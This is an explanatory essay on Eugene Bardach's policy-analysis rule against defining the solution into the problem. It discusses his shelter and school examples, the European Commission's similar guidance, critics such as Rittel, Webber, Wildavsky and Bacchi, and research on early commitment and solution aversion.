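# Bardach's rule against defining the solution into a policy problem

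## What Bardach's rule says and where it comes from

Policy analysis compares possible courses of action on a public problem, usually for a client who must decide, such as a government department, a city, a charity or a firm. One of the most widely used introductions to it is a short handbook by Eugene Bardach (1940–2026), a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his advice on how to begin, Bardach says that the sentence stating the problem should not contain a remedy. An analyst who writes that there is too little shelter for homeless families has settled on shelter before considering anything else. Bardach calls this mistake defining the solution into the problem.

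### Bardach and his handbook

Bardach took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1969 and became one of the founding faculty of its school of public policy in 1970, according to a biography from the World Governments Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. From 1973 he taught the school's policy analysis workshops, where students worked on live problems for local officials, public agencies and nonprofit managers. Their projects included California's aquaculture policy and how international donors should spread the use of cook stoves. He also spent 1974–75 in the policy analysis office of the US Interior Department. He supervised over 600 field projects, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Eugene Bardach*. He died on April 24, 2026, and the professional association he had once led held an online celebration of his life that June, announced in APPAM's *Eugene Bardach* (2026).

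In the fourth edition of *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*, Bardach (2012) recalls that he and his colleagues assigned so much work that some students skipped lectures and missed ideas he thought essential. He wrote those ideas up as a handout, which grew as colleagues at other universities passed it around and a website based at the University of Washington posted it. Sasha Dobrovolsky, a former undergraduate of his, then founded a small, short-lived publishing house, Berkeley Academic Press, and published the handout as its first book, *The Eight-Step Path of Policy Analysis*. According to Brookings, that book won Bardach the 1998 Donald T. Campbell Award, a prize for contributions to the methodology of the field.

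Bardach wrote the rule as advice for beginners, especially master's students about to start a first project, and he had watched hundreds of such projects go well or badly. He supports it with a one-sentence reason and two examples, and cites no study showing that analysts who follow it do better work. That is normal for a craft manual, but it means the rule's authority rests on his experience and on whether his reasoning holds up.

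### What the first step does to the other seven

Bardach calls his method the Eightfold Path. The analyst defines the problem, gathers evidence, constructs the alternatives, picks the criteria for judging them, projects what each alternative would bring about, faces the trade-offs, decides, and tells the story to the client or a wider audience. The alternatives are the courses of action to compare, including leaving things as they are. Analysts don't have to follow these steps in order. They gather evidence throughout, and Bardach expects them to revise their problem definition as they learn. Sometimes the client has already settled a step, as when the client says that a program needs another million dollars next year and tells the analyst to find it, which leaves the analyst no room to define the problem.

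When the analyst writes the problem definition, a good deal depends on it. The definition is only a sentence or two stating what is wrong, but it supplies the reason for doing the project and guides the search for evidence. Bardach regards shortage of time as about as dangerous to good analysis as political bias, and possibly more so, so he advises collecting only data that can become evidence bearing on the problem. An analyst who follows this advice will use the definition to decide what to collect, and will probably never collect data on anything it leaves out.

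Suppose a city asks for a study of homelessness. A definition about shelter leads the analyst to collect figures on beds, occupancy rates and the cost of each new place. A definition about homeless families leads the analyst to collect those figures too, along with eviction records, rents, and where the families were living six months earlier. The evidence collected affects which alternatives the analyst thinks of, since someone who has spent a month reading about beds is unlikely to propose a scheme for preventing evictions.

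The effect lasts to the end of the project. Bardach says the final problem definition will probably help to structure the analyst's story. In his sketch of a typical report, the description of the problem comes first, before the alternatives, their projected outcomes and the trade-offs among them. A client who reads on the first page that the city is short of shelter will read the rest of the report as a choice among shelters.

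Much of the initial wording of a problem comes from clients, who describe their troubles in what Bardach calls issue rhetoric, the ordinary language of debate in their political surroundings. He tells analysts to use this rhetoric as material for a provisional definition but not simply to echo it, partly because it often includes a supposed cause. Accepting such causes too easily is the second of the two pitfalls he describes at this step. The same caution applies to remedies. A housing charity will tend to talk about housing and a police department about policing, so an analyst who copies the client's phrase may also copy the client's preferred answer.

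### The rule itself

The rule comes near the end of Step One. Bardach writes that a problem definition should not include an implicit solution that has slipped in through "semantic carelessness", because solutions must be "evaluated empirically and not legitimated merely by definition". The analyst should therefore limit the definition to description and leave open where to look for solutions. A solution is built in when the wording takes a remedy for granted, often by calling its absence the problem.

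Bardach's word "carelessness" suggests an accident. He has in mind an analyst who uses a familiar phrase without noticing what it commits them to. He does not discuss here the advocate who deliberately words a problem so that only one answer fits. The problem statement would have the same defect in either case, but advice to be more careful will help only the careless analyst.

The word "legitimated" shows that Bardach objects to accepting a solution before comparing it with the alternatives. His rule leaves open the possibility that more shelter is the best thing a city could buy. In the Eightfold Path, the analyst sets a remedy beside its rivals, projects what each would achieve, and compares them on stated criteria. An analyst who builds shelter into the problem definition may still rigorously compare large shelters with small ones, or public with private ones, but won't consider whether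 shelter is better than other uses of the money, because the problem has already been defined as a lack of shelter.

Bardach wants the "description" to be evaluative. Earlier in the same step, he asks for a definition that conveys that something is wrong with the world, and he recommends the word "too" for this: too big, too small, growing too fast. Both of his corrected wordings contain "too many". The definition should leave out the remedy but can keep the value judgment, although he warns that people will dispute it.

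### Shelter and schools

Bardach's first example of what to avoid is "There is too little shelter for homeless families." He recommends "Too many families are homeless" instead. He says the first wording may keep an analyst from thinking about ways to prevent families from becoming homeless. These might include emergency help with rent or mediation between tenants and landlords. The first wording also hides options for families who have already lost their homes, such as moving them straight into permanent housing.

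The wording also changes what counts as success. Under the first wording, a city has solved its problem once it has a bed for every homeless family, even if the number of homeless families has not fallen. Under the second, that city would have made little progress. The difference is clearer when the definitions include numbers, as Bardach advises. To show how to state a range, he gives a sample estimate of 250,000 homeless people in families, with the true number perhaps anywhere between 100,000 and 400,000. That figure measures homelessness itself, whereas the matching figure for the shelter wording would be the number of missing beds, which measures how far off one particular remedy is.

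The second bad example is "New schools are being built too slowly." This definition assumes that the solution is construction, which Bardach says may hide two other options, using existing buildings more efficiently and distance learning. In an earlier list of commonly overlooked opportunities, he observes that many communities use their school buildings for limited purposes during only part of the day and part of the year, though he adds that school officials would warn against assuming the spare capacity is easy to use. A district with spare capacity could consider staggered sessions or a year-round calendar before buying land.

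His replacement is "There are too many schoolchildren relative to the currently available classroom space." This fixes the problem less completely than his revision of the shelter sentence. He removed the building program but still defines the problem by classroom space, which distance learning makes less important. A better definition would describe what crowding does to children, for instance that too many of them are in classes too large for them to learn well. That version allows for more teachers or different teaching, as well as more classrooms.

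Bardach does not follow the rule very strictly himself. At the start of Step One, he shows how to think in terms of deficit and excess with a model definition: the number of school-age children in California is growing by 140,000 a year, while the ability to develop physical facilities for them is growing much more slowly. This is close to the sentence about slow school building that he rejects a few pages later. It is somewhat better because it starts from the children and gives a number, but it can still easily be read as a call for construction. Since he comes this close to breaking the rule in the chapter where he states it, the line between a problem and a built-in solution is probably less sharp than his two pairs make it look.

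### The rule through the editions

The rule has been in the handbook since at least the 2000 edition, which lists it in the table of contents. Editions before the fourth also had an appendix summarizing Bardach's "semantic tips", his advice about how wording can help or mislead an analyst. For the fourth edition, in 2012, he removed the appendix and marked the tips, including this rule, with an icon wherever they came up in the text.

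By the fifth edition of *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*, published in late 2015, Bardach had a co-author, Eric Patashnik, a political scientist now at Brown University who earned his doctorate at Berkeley. The sixth edition (Bardach and Patashnik, 2019), published in October 2019, kept the eight steps but expanded the name of the seventh from "Decide!" to "Stop, Focus, Narrow, Deepen, Decide!"

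Under common pitfalls in problem definition, the detailed contents of the seventh edition (Bardach and Patashnik, 2024) list the too-easy acceptance of causal claims and a newer item, ignoring the context of the problem, but not defining the solution into the problem. The omission is weak evidence that the rule has gone, since it may only reflect layout. In the 2012 text, the pitfall about causes has its own heading, while the rule about solutions opens with the label "Semantic Tip", and a contents list compiled from headings could easily leave out a labeled tip.

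Teachers continued to use it. In September 2024 Rony Rodriguez-Ramirez, a graduate student in education policy at Harvard, ran a workshop on problem definition based on the sixth edition. The slides, Rodriguez-Ramirez (2024), *Define the Problem*, give the shelter example with Bardach's correction and include a fair question for the students. Bardach recommends thinking in terms of deficit and excess, and "too little" describes a deficit, so why is "too little shelter" wrong?

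The slides also show how easy the mistake is to make. One student group was working on blended financing, which combines public or charitable money with private investment, for the Akanksha schools in India. Rodriguez-Ramirez advises the group to state the shortage of blended financing as the core issue, on the same slide where he warns it against "solution bias". But blended financing is one way of paying for schools, so calling its shortage the problem builds a solution into the definition, as the bad example does with shelter.

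## How to tell a built-in solution from a problem

Rodriguez-Ramirez left the students to work out why "too little shelter" is wrong even though it describes a deficit. Bardach's advice about deficit and excess concerns the form of the sentence, while the rule about solutions concerns its content. "Too little" is a good start to a problem definition if the next words name something people want for itself rather than a means of getting it.

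Families want a home for its own sake, but they want a shelter bed because they have no home, and most would rather never need one. "Too many families are homeless" and "Too few families have a home" describe the same shortage, since "homeless" means lacking a home. Neither wording commits a city to one way of getting families into homes or keeping them there.

A problem stated as an excess can also contain a solution. Bardach describes a group of Berkeley students working for the Oakland Police Department who started with the problem of "too many halfway houses for the mentally ill in our city". Anyone who accepts that definition will look for ways to close halfway houses or keep new ones out. The students struggled to escape their client's assumptions, but eventually decided that the main problem was how badly some of the houses were run. Rodriguez-Ramirez builds in a solution this way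 in a slide advising a group that was studying Harvard admissions. He suggests framing the problem as "an excess reliance on standardized tests", for which the obvious solution is to rely on them less. If the group is worried about unequal access to the university, it could say so and treat the tests as one possible cause.

One of Bardach's model definitions, which has no built-in solution, is that farms' demand for water is outgrowing what suppliers can provide without intolerable expense or environmental damage. An analyst could start from there and consider reservoirs, the price of water, or which crops farmers grow.

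### Two questions to ask

Bardach offers no procedure for separating ends from means, but two questions, which are not his, do most of the work. The analyst first writes down the trouble in words that leave out the missing thing, and then asks:

- Could someone supply the missing thing in full and the trouble remain?
- Could the trouble end without it?

If both answers are no, the shortage is itself the problem, and the sentence is a fair definition of it. If either answer is yes, the missing thing is a means of solving the problem. The worse case is when the problem could be solved without it, because other solutions then exist and the wording obscures them.

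The shelter wording fails on both counts. Families with shelter beds are still homeless, and rent assistance or permanent housing could end their homelessness without adding shelter beds.

"There is no vaccine for this disease" is harder to classify. The problem is that people fall ill and die, which might continue even with a vaccine if poor countries can't afford it, people refuse it, or its protection fades. Whether the problem could be solved without a vaccine depends on the disease. Health authorities stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak without one by finding and isolating cases. But a vaccine may be the only way to stop an infection that spreads before anyone feels ill and that doctors can't treat, in which case the definition leaves out few, if any, alternatives. The analyst needs evidence about the disease to know this, so the claim that a vaccine is needed belongs later in the analysis,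 where someone can dispute it. A safer definition would state how many people fall ill and die.

For a water utility, "Too few people have clean water" states a problem without building in a solution. The utility's concern is that people have nothing clean to drink, and only clean water would end that. The sentence also leaves the method open, since wells, pipes, household filters and tankers could all provide the water. "There are too few wells" would build in a solution because it names one of those methods. "Too few people have clean water" also builds in a solution if the analyst works for a health ministry and the concern is that children are dying of diarrhea, because clean water is then only one way to prevent those deaths. Children who have it can still fall ill where sanitation is bad, and rehydration treatment can save many children who don't have it.

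The questions give an answer only after someone has decided what the trouble is, and an analyst can always go a step further and ask why that trouble matters. People want clean water for their health, and they want health so that they can work and enjoy their lives. A definition at the end of this chain, such as "people's lives are worse than they could be", rules out no remedy and gives no guidance about what to look for. Bardach wants a definition that is analytically manageable and gives the political system some chance of success, so he would stop well before that. An analyst can sensibly stop at the first condition that the people affected would complain about even if it led to nothing else.

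### Diagnostic definitions

Bardach distinguishes the troubles that citizens feel from the conditions that they, or analysts working for them, believe cause trouble. A problem definition that names a supposed cause instead of the trouble itself is a diagnostic definition. He says these definitions can be useful but are treacherous, and accepting their causal claims too easily is the second of his two pitfalls. People tend to think that authors may define terms however they like, so they may not scrutinize a causal claim inside a definition as they would elsewhere.

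Bardach's example is "too much cocaine use". Some people see cocaine use as a problem only if it leads to crime, poor health or the breakup of families. Bardach tells the analyst to find out whether it does, and to what degree, before working with the definition. The degree matters because if cocaine accounts for a tenth of a city's crime, a program that halves cocaine use will leave nearly all of the crime in place. For a reader who thinks drug use is wrong in itself, the definition is not diagnostic, because it states the problem directly.

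In another of Bardach's examples, one of the problems with air pollution is that states "have not been willing to force motorists" to keep their engines and exhaust systems in order. The supposed cause in this diagnosis is very nearly the absence of a policy. By the two questions, it is a built-in solution, because states could enforce maintenance strictly and still have dirty air from factories and heavier traffic, and they could also clean the air in other ways, such as requiring new cars to pollute less. Bardach presents it as the kind of definition that is sometimes useful, but he immediately imagines that the diagnosis is wrong and that lax enforcement matters little.

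Checking the diagnosis, Bardach's remedy for the second pitfall, would not be enough here. Suppose badly kept engines do cause much of the pollution. A state could still choose between compulsory inspections, free repairs and payments to owners who scrap old cars, but the wording already has compulsion built in. Bardach observes, in his advice on constructing alternatives, that people can cure a problem without understanding its causes. Drug companies sell many successful products that work in unknown ways on conditions nobody can explain. If people can find a remedy without knowing the cause, then knowing the cause doesn't settle which remedy is best either. An analyst who wants to keep the diagnosis could write "Badly maintained cars cause too much of the state's air pollution." Someone could measure whether that is true, and it leaves open what the state should do.

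### How sharp the line is

Once the analyst has decided what the trouble is, the two questions usually have clear answers. The harm a built-in solution does depends on how many serious alternatives the wording rules out. "Too little shelter" rules out most of what a city might do. Bardach's improved school wording still mentions classroom space but rules out much less, and the vaccine wording may rule out nothing if the disease is bad enough.

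In a quiz in the Harvard slides, Rodriguez-Ramirez asks students to pick the strongest of four problem statements about teachers, which build in a solution to varying degrees. Two of them explicitly recommend higher salaries. Another attributes the shortage of qualified teachers entering the workforce to inadequate pay and poor working conditions, a diagnosis that all but prescribes a pay rise. The cleanest of the four mentions only the shortage of new teachers and its results, overcrowded classrooms and unqualified staff. But its focus on new teachers still leaves out one solution, which is to relieve the crowding by keeping more of the teachers a district already has.

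In other cases the answer depends on a value judgment, so two analysts could disagree without either misreading the definition. To show how a number improves a definition, Bardach offers "Too many people with annual incomes over $60,000 are living in subsidized apartments." This states a problem if the concern is that prosperous tenants are taking public money, but if the concern is that poor families can't get an apartment, it builds in the solution of moving the better-off tenants out and hides the option of building more apartments.

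A problem definition is worth rewriting when its wording rules out an option the client might choose. Otherwise, the analyst does not need to remove every trace of a solution from it.

### "The real problem is..."

According to Bardach, analysts who hear themselves saying "Aha, but that's not the real problem" and then naming the real one are probably building a solution into the problem definition. He argues that although some ways of conceiving of a problem are better than others, it stretches ordinary usage to call one problem more real than another.

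People in policy debates often call a favorite cause or remedy "the real problem". At a meeting about homelessness, for example, someone may say that the real problem is zoning, or the lack of drug treatment, which makes it sound more important than the trouble everyone else was discussing. Often the speaker means "the main cause". Substituting those words turns the remark into a causal claim, which people can check as Bardach recommends for any diagnostic definition.

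But people also say "the real problem" when they are taking a solution out of a problem definition. "The real problem isn't a lack of shelter, it's that so many families are homeless" is the correction Bardach wants. The students in Oakland could fairly have told the police that the real problem was bad management. Bardach tells their story to show how an analyst's understanding can improve during a project, and he calls bad management the "main problem", which seems to mean the same thing.

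A problem definition can also have a built-in solution without containing the phrase, and such cases are probably more common among beginners. Neither of Bardach's own bad examples, on shelter and on schools, contains it. An analyst who copies "too little shelter" from a client's letter isn't correcting anybody, so has no reason to say "real". The phrase is therefore most useful as a reminder to ask the two questions about whatever comes after it.

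### The European Commission's version

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, gives its officials a similar rule. Tool 13 of its *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023) explains how to analyze problems in an impact assessment, a study of a proposal's likely effects. According to the toolbox, officials commonly make the mistake of concluding that a problem exists because the EU does not yet have some policy framework, regulatory measure or database. They often present these "missing elements" as the "lack of" a policy instrument. The Commission says that their absence is not a problem as such, and that they may be possible solutions to a problem that officials have yet to define properly.

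This rule is narrower than Bardach's because it covers missing policy instruments but not missing shelters or classrooms. That also makes it easier to apply, since an official can recognize a regulation or a licensing regime as an instrument without a theory of ends and means.

The European Commission accepts one kind of "lack" as a problem, a "lack of progress" towards objectives policymakers have already defined, such as the United Nations' sustainable development goals. This fits the distinction between ends and means if the objective is an end. But if governments have agreed on a target for a means, such as a number of charging stations for electric cars, a complaint about lack of progress still contains a built-in solution.

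Tool 13 also warns against "backward engineering", in which officials analyze the problem with a specific policy option in mind. The European Commission says that this undermines the quality of the analysis and hurts the credibility of the whole assessment. It is harder to detect than the carelessness that Bardach describes, because the problem statement itself can be worded correctly. An official could choose the one problem in a field that only the favored law would relieve, and describe it in a sentence that passes both questions.

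Officials state the problem, then separately list its causes, or "drivers", and assess how much each one matters. This should make the rule easier to follow. In the toolbox's example, the problem is the number of deaths from road accidents, and the drivers include car design, driver behavior and inadequate infrastructure. Bad driving has its own causes, including phone use, fatigue and inadequate training. "Inadequate infrastructure" and "inadequate training" still sound like missing remedies, but they do less harm here because officials have to weigh them against other causes of the same deaths. Officials still seem to find the task difficult. The European Commission says its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the assessments, criticizes the identification of problems more often than anything else.

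The rule quoted here is from the July 2023 edition of the toolbox, and its wording may change. The European Commission's *Better regulation* page dates the current toolbox to December 1, 2025. The contents list still includes Tool 13, in a chapter marked as having updated elements. The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) stated in April that a further revision is planned.

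### When the client has already chosen

Bardach says his advice about deficit and excess does not help when the problem is already a well-structured choice, such as whether to dump dredging spoils in the Bay or out in the Pacific. Nor does it help when the analyst has to invent a way to reach a fixed objective, such as finding grant money to close a budget gap. He considers these problems for the analyst, but not the substantive kind that the first step is about. He also says that when a client asks for a design, such as a way to protect a subway system from terrorist attack, the problem definition is settled and the analyst's creative work lies in the other steps.

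The rule against built-in solutions hardly applies in such cases, because the analyst isn't the one defining the problem. Someone asked to choose between two dumping sites does nothing wrong by writing about dumping sites. But a client may ask for a means without having compared it with alternatives. One of Bardach's design problems is to increase the use of a region's mass transit by 20 percent over three years. Most people would want this for the sake of less traffic, cleaner air or a way to get to work, and there may be cheaper ways to provide some of these. Bardach expects the people involved to reconsider such a target as the work goes on, for instance if there is too little money for new buses or the drivers' union resists a schedule change. He also advises designers to go back occasionally and ask what social problem they are trying to relieve.

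The European Commission is stricter. It expects officials to establish thorough evidence that a problem exists even when politicians have committed themselves to tackling it, although it accepts that long technical preparation or talks with stakeholders may leave few alternatives to compare. An analyst with one client and three weeks can't always insist on that much evidence, but a short conversation is enough to find out whether the client chose the remedy after considering others or simply mentioned it first.

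## Why keep the solution out, and whether it can be done

Spelled out, Bardach's argument for the rule has three premises:

1. A remedy that an analyst writes into the problem definition escapes testing.
2. Committing to a remedy early narrows the search for others.
3. An analyst can describe a problem without describing a remedy.

Bardach states the premise about testing and hints at the one about searching in his comments on the shelter example. He assumes that an analyst can separate the problem from the solution, which several other policy writers deny.

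### Does the remedy escape testing?

Analysts already test remedies at Step Five of the Eightfold Path, where they project the outcomes of each alternative. Bardach considers this the hardest step. An analyst who defined the problem as "too little shelter" would still have to estimate how many families new shelters would take in, what they would cost and what side effects they would have. Bardach also tells analysts to put "let present trends continue" on their first list of alternatives, so even an analyst who considers only shelters has something to compare them with. If shelters would do no good, the projections ought to show it.

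Those projections can change people's minds. In an experiment in the 2025 paper *Side effects may include*, people thought less of a policy after listing its consequences, in all seven policy areas tested. The drop was larger for theft of office supplies, the one area where participants had proposed the solution themselves, though one example can't establish a general pattern. If most people overrate a remedy until they work through its consequences, an analyst who works through them will catch some bad ideas, including those built into the problem definition.

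But projecting outcomes lets an analyst compare a remedy only with the other options on the list. Suppose a shelter place for one family costs a city $30,000 a year, while emergency rent payments would keep a family in its home for $6,000. An analyst working from the shelter wording compares three kinds of shelter, finds one that costs $26,000, and recommends it. Even if every projection is accurate, the city will spend more than four times what it needed to on each family.

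The analyst might still come across rent payments, because Bardach advises looking for ideas in a checklist of things governments do, such as taxing, regulating and subsidizing. But rent payments add no shelter beds, so they would score zero if the problem were defined as a shortage of beds. To compare them fairly, the analyst would have to rewrite the definition. The first premise is therefore too strong as it stands. A built-in remedy can still fail a test against doing nothing, but it is not fairly compared with the alternatives most likely to beat it.

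### Does committing early narrow the search?

Much of the evidence on early commitment comes from management research. In *Surprising but true*, Paul Nutt (1999) reported on 356 decisions by managers in medium to large organizations in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of them public agencies. He interviewed the main participants, classified how they had set a direction, and followed each decision for two years to see whether the organization kept using what it had chosen.

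| How managers set a direction | Decisions | Sustained for two years | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a ready-made idea | 131 | 56% | 42% |
| Analyzed a problem | 92 | 55% | 44% |
| Set an objective | 107 | 70% | 58% |
| Showed that performance fell short of a norm, then suggested ways to improve | 26 | 96% | 92% |

In one of the failures, an air-conditioning manufacturer accepted another company's idea for a solar heat pump. The design needed a part called a heat wheel, and the manufacturer spent eight years looking for a material to make it from. Meanwhile, the chief executive did not try to redesign the pump without the wheel or look for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. Nutt says managers in this position don't ask questions such as "How do we increase sales?", which would have allowed the manufacturer to consider other products.

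The second row of the table shows that managers who began by analyzing a problem did no better than those who began with a solution, which is awkward for a handbook whose first step is to define the problem. One of Nutt's two explanations is that managers who think they have a problem with advertising look only for advertising solutions. "A problem with advertising" is a diagnostic definition of poor sales, a kind of definition Bardach also warns about. At an Ohio agency with a growing backlog of benefit appeals, managers looked for faster ways to handle claims and began processing similar ones in batches. The backlog grew until claims took a year, and then the director happened to find a loophole in the law that had eased the eligibility requirements and brought in the extra claims.

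Managers who set objectives did better, which favors the rule, because an objective such as lower costs leaves the means open, much as "too many families are homeless" does. Nutt's other explanation counts against even well-worded problem definitions. He found that listing problems makes people defensive because they expect to be blamed. A city's housing department might react that way to a report that opens with the number of homeless families.

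Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organization adopted it and kept to it, so a completed merger would qualify even if it lost money, as would a city's unnecessary shelters if they stayed open. The managers also chose their own methods, and those who set objectives may have had easier decisions. The figures therefore show that starting from a ready-made idea often goes with failure to carry it through, but not that it causes worse choices. Nutt also didn't study how problem statements were worded. His result on options is closer to Bardach's concern. Success rose from 56 to 70 percent when managers developed more than one option, which they did in fewer than a fifth of their decisions.

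Experiments can separate the effect of early commitment from the difficulty of the task. David Jansson and Steven Smith, in *Design Fixation* (1991), gave engineering students problems such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a flawed example design. They produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs shared more features with the example, including features that the instructions ruled out. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation and found signs of it in professional engineers too.

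These experiments support the rule in one respect, because they suggest that telling people to avoid a bad idea works less well than not showing it to them. An analyst who keeps the shelter wording and resolves to think broadly may have the same trouble. But fixation from a single sentence is probably weaker, because the students saw a picture of a particular object and had a short time to design something similar. The word "shelter" names a whole class of remedies, and an analyst has weeks to read and talk to people who disagree.

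Professionals can also overlook alternatives they already know. *Evocation and elaboration of solutions* describes a designer who adopted a standard shape with rectangular faces for an unfurling antenna in an aerospace project. The designer knew of another shape, with triangular faces, but mentioned it only when the experimenter asked whether the proposed solution was the only one. This resembles what Bardach fears, though the study covers only one person on one project.

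There is also some evidence that framing matters little. *How does framing influence preference for multiple solutions to societal problems?* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers emphasized the multiple causes, impacts or solutions of a problem, then measured whether people preferred a combination of solutions to a single one. The framing made little difference, mainly because most people in the control group already preferred the combination. The researchers suggest that this preference may be partly due to participants having no budget to keep to. Participants also chose from solutions they were given, whereas an analyst has to think of them. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that wording has much effect on how people choose from a full list, but it provides little evidence about whether wording affects which solutions an analyst thinks of.

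Early commitment probably narrows the search, but none of these studies compared analysts who started from "too little shelter" with analysts who started from "too many families are homeless". A policy school could run that experiment cheaply.

### Can anyone describe a problem without a remedy?

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that social policy problems are "wicked". They meant, among other things, that nobody can formulate such a problem definitively, because the information needed to understand it depends on one's ideas for solving it. An analyst who thinks job training might reduce poverty needs to know which skills poor people lack, while one considering regional investment needs to know where employers have closed. To collect all the relevant information in advance, an analyst would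 have to list every conceivable solution.

Rittel and Webber add that tracing a problem to a cause already points to a solution. If planners recognize deficient mental health services as part of the problem, then better services are part of the solution. This is true of diagnostic definitions, which Bardach tells analysts to treat with suspicion. Rittel and Webber would answer that planners can't do much about a problem until they have some idea of its causes. They are right about the analysis as a whole, but an analyst can write the first sentence without a complete account of homelessness, and can count homeless families before having any theory of why they lost their homes.

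Bardach's advice to keep revising the definition answers most of the remaining objection. He expects analysts to "sculpt" the definition as they rule out alternatives, so he accepts that ideas about solutions affect how they understand a problem. The Oakland students who changed their definition from the number of halfway houses to how the houses were managed had learned something about what could be done.

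William Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* recounts a similar point that the economist Herbert Simon made about design. An architect commissioned to design a custom house begins without a floor plan, a number of floors or a choice of materials, and settles these while checking with the client. The problem becomes well structured as the architect solves it. Dunn also complains that scholars define wicked problems mostly as whatever isn't tame, which makes the category ambiguous. Calling homelessness wicked therefore doesn't show that nobody can state the problem without including a remedy.

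Revision has no natural end, however. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, and analysts who follow Bardach will stop for the same reasons. Their final definition of the problem may still reflect the few solutions they had time to consider.

Even when analysts plan to revise the definition, revision works better if the first wording hasn't committed anyone to a solution. By the time an analyst who started with "too little shelter" corrects it, they have spent weeks collecting figures on beds, and the client may have told colleagues to expect a report on shelters. Nutt's managers found it hard to abandon an idea once they had spent money on it, partly because they feared admitting failure.

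#### "No solution, no problem"

Another denial came from Aaron Wildavsky, the founding dean of Bardach's own school, who popularized the saying "No solution, no problem" in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979). On this view, a condition that nobody can do anything about is a misfortune, and an analyst who defines it as a policy problem wastes the client's time. David Dery took a related position in *Problem Definition in Policy Analysis* (1984), which Bardach quotes in a footnote. Dery prefers to treat problems as "opportunities for improvement". For him, defining a problem means searching for and examining possible solutions until the analyst has a choice between them.

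Dunn considers Wildavsky's saying a typical "Type III error", which means formulating the wrong problem. The term is modeled on the false positives and false negatives of statistics, known as Type I and Type II errors. Dunn illustrates such errors with a fable about an office building whose tenants complain that the elevators are slow. Engineers propose more elevators, faster ones, or a computer to control them, but the manager finds that the rents would not cover any of these. Then an assistant suggests putting mirrors in the elevator lobbies. The tenants had complained because they were bored, and they mind the wait less when they have something to look at. A manager who believed "no solution, no problem" might have given up once the engineers' proposals proved too expensive.

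The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But it shows the risk of accepting that a problem exists only once you have a solution: people who look in the wrong place will conclude that there is no solution, and therefore no problem. It also illustrates Bardach's rule, because "the elevators are too slow" suggests speeding them up, while "tenants hate waiting for the elevators" also allows for installing mirrors.

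Wildavsky's view and Bardach's rule are usually compatible, because Wildavsky requires that some remedy exist and Bardach asks only that the definition not name it. An analyst can check that cities can reduce homelessness and still write "too many families are homeless". The analyst can also revise the definition later, dropping or narrowing the problem after finding that nothing would relieve it.

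Dery's approach fits better than Bardach's where nobody has complained. Bardach's list of overlooked opportunities includes a city hiring civilians to do clerical work that police officers now do at higher pay. Most residents have never thought of this as a problem, and the opportunity is hard to describe without mentioning the cheaper staff. An analyst could write "the city pays too much for police clerical work", but probably only after thinking of the remedy. In such cases the solution comes first, however the problem is worded. The analyst can still compare hiring civilians with other ways of saving the money.

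#### Bacchi's objection

Carol Bacchi, an Australian political theorist, rejects the separation of problems from policies altogether. In *“Problem representations” Part II*, she argues that every policy proposal contains a picture of the problem it is meant to address. For example, a proposal to train women so that more of them reach positions of influence represents the problem as women's lack of training. In her view, the policy produces the problem as a particular kind of problem, rather than responding to one that officials had already noticed. She also holds that there is no "real" problem behind the competing pictures for an analyst to describe more accurately.

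Her claim that every proposal implies a problem is compatible with the rule, and even helps an analyst apply it. Anyone who suspects a built-in solution can ask what the favored proposal assumes to be wrong, and check whether the problem definition simply repeats it. But her claim doesn't mean that every problem statement implies a proposal. "Too few women hold positions of influence" leaves open whether to offer training, change how employers promote people, or set quotas.

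Revising a definition can't answer Bacchi's deeper claim that no problem exists apart from how people represent it, because the revised definition is also a representation. For example, "Too many families are homeless" leaves out single adults and treats homelessness as something that happens to households and that a government should reduce. An analyst could revise the sentence to include single people, but Bacchi could then ask what the new version takes for granted.

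The rule can still hold, because Bardach never asked for a neutral description. It requires only that some wordings allow more of the serious remedies than others, and "too many families are homeless" allows more than "too little shelter". Bacchi could accept that comparison and still object to the whole exercise. She writes that "the goal is not to solve 'problems'" but to examine how they work as a means of governing. An analyst whose client must decide next month has a different job, though asking whom a definition leaves out would improve the analysis.

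### The cost in persuasion

A built-in solution can also make people doubt that the problem exists. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three on environmental issues and one on crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22 percent of Republicans said temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, and 55 percent did when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. The policy made no difference to the Democrats' answers.

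The study on crime found a similar reaction among people with liberal views on guns. They were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws than when it was to tighten them. The effect therefore does not seem limited to conservatives or to climate change.

The samples were small. Duke Today reports between 120 and 188 people in each experiment, so the percentages for Republicans probably rest on a few dozen people each, and the researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) offer some support from a larger survey, though it is not a replication. Belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a climate policy among 433 Republicans, and the relationship was weaker among 458 Democrats. This could be because disliking the policy makes people doubt the problem,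 or because doubting the problem makes them oppose the policy, and Van Boven and colleagues say their data can't settle which.

Campbell and Kay's experiments bear more directly on Bardach's rule than the research on managers and engineers does, because participants read a problem and a remedy together. An analyst who tells a council that the city has too little shelter may lead members who oppose shelters to question how many families are homeless. But the two percentages compare an unwelcome remedy with a welcome one. They don't show how many Republicans would have accepted the forecast with no policy attached, so they don't establish that leaving the remedy out is most persuasive. An advocate could even conclude that it's better to include a remedy the audience likes.

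Readers may also guess the remedy when the problem definition leaves it out. Campbell and Kay attribute part of Republicans' skepticism about environmental science to the solutions that people discuss most. Readers who already have those solutions in mind may resist the problem definition itself. This complicates the advice of Matthew Taylor, a former adviser to Tony Blair, repeated in On Think Tanks' *Solution Aversion* (2014), to win agreement on the problem before asking anyone to agree with a solution. For such readers, an analyst could keep the problem definition free of remedies and soon afterwards mention several possible ones, including at least one that they might support.

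## Is the lack of a licensing regime the problem with AI?

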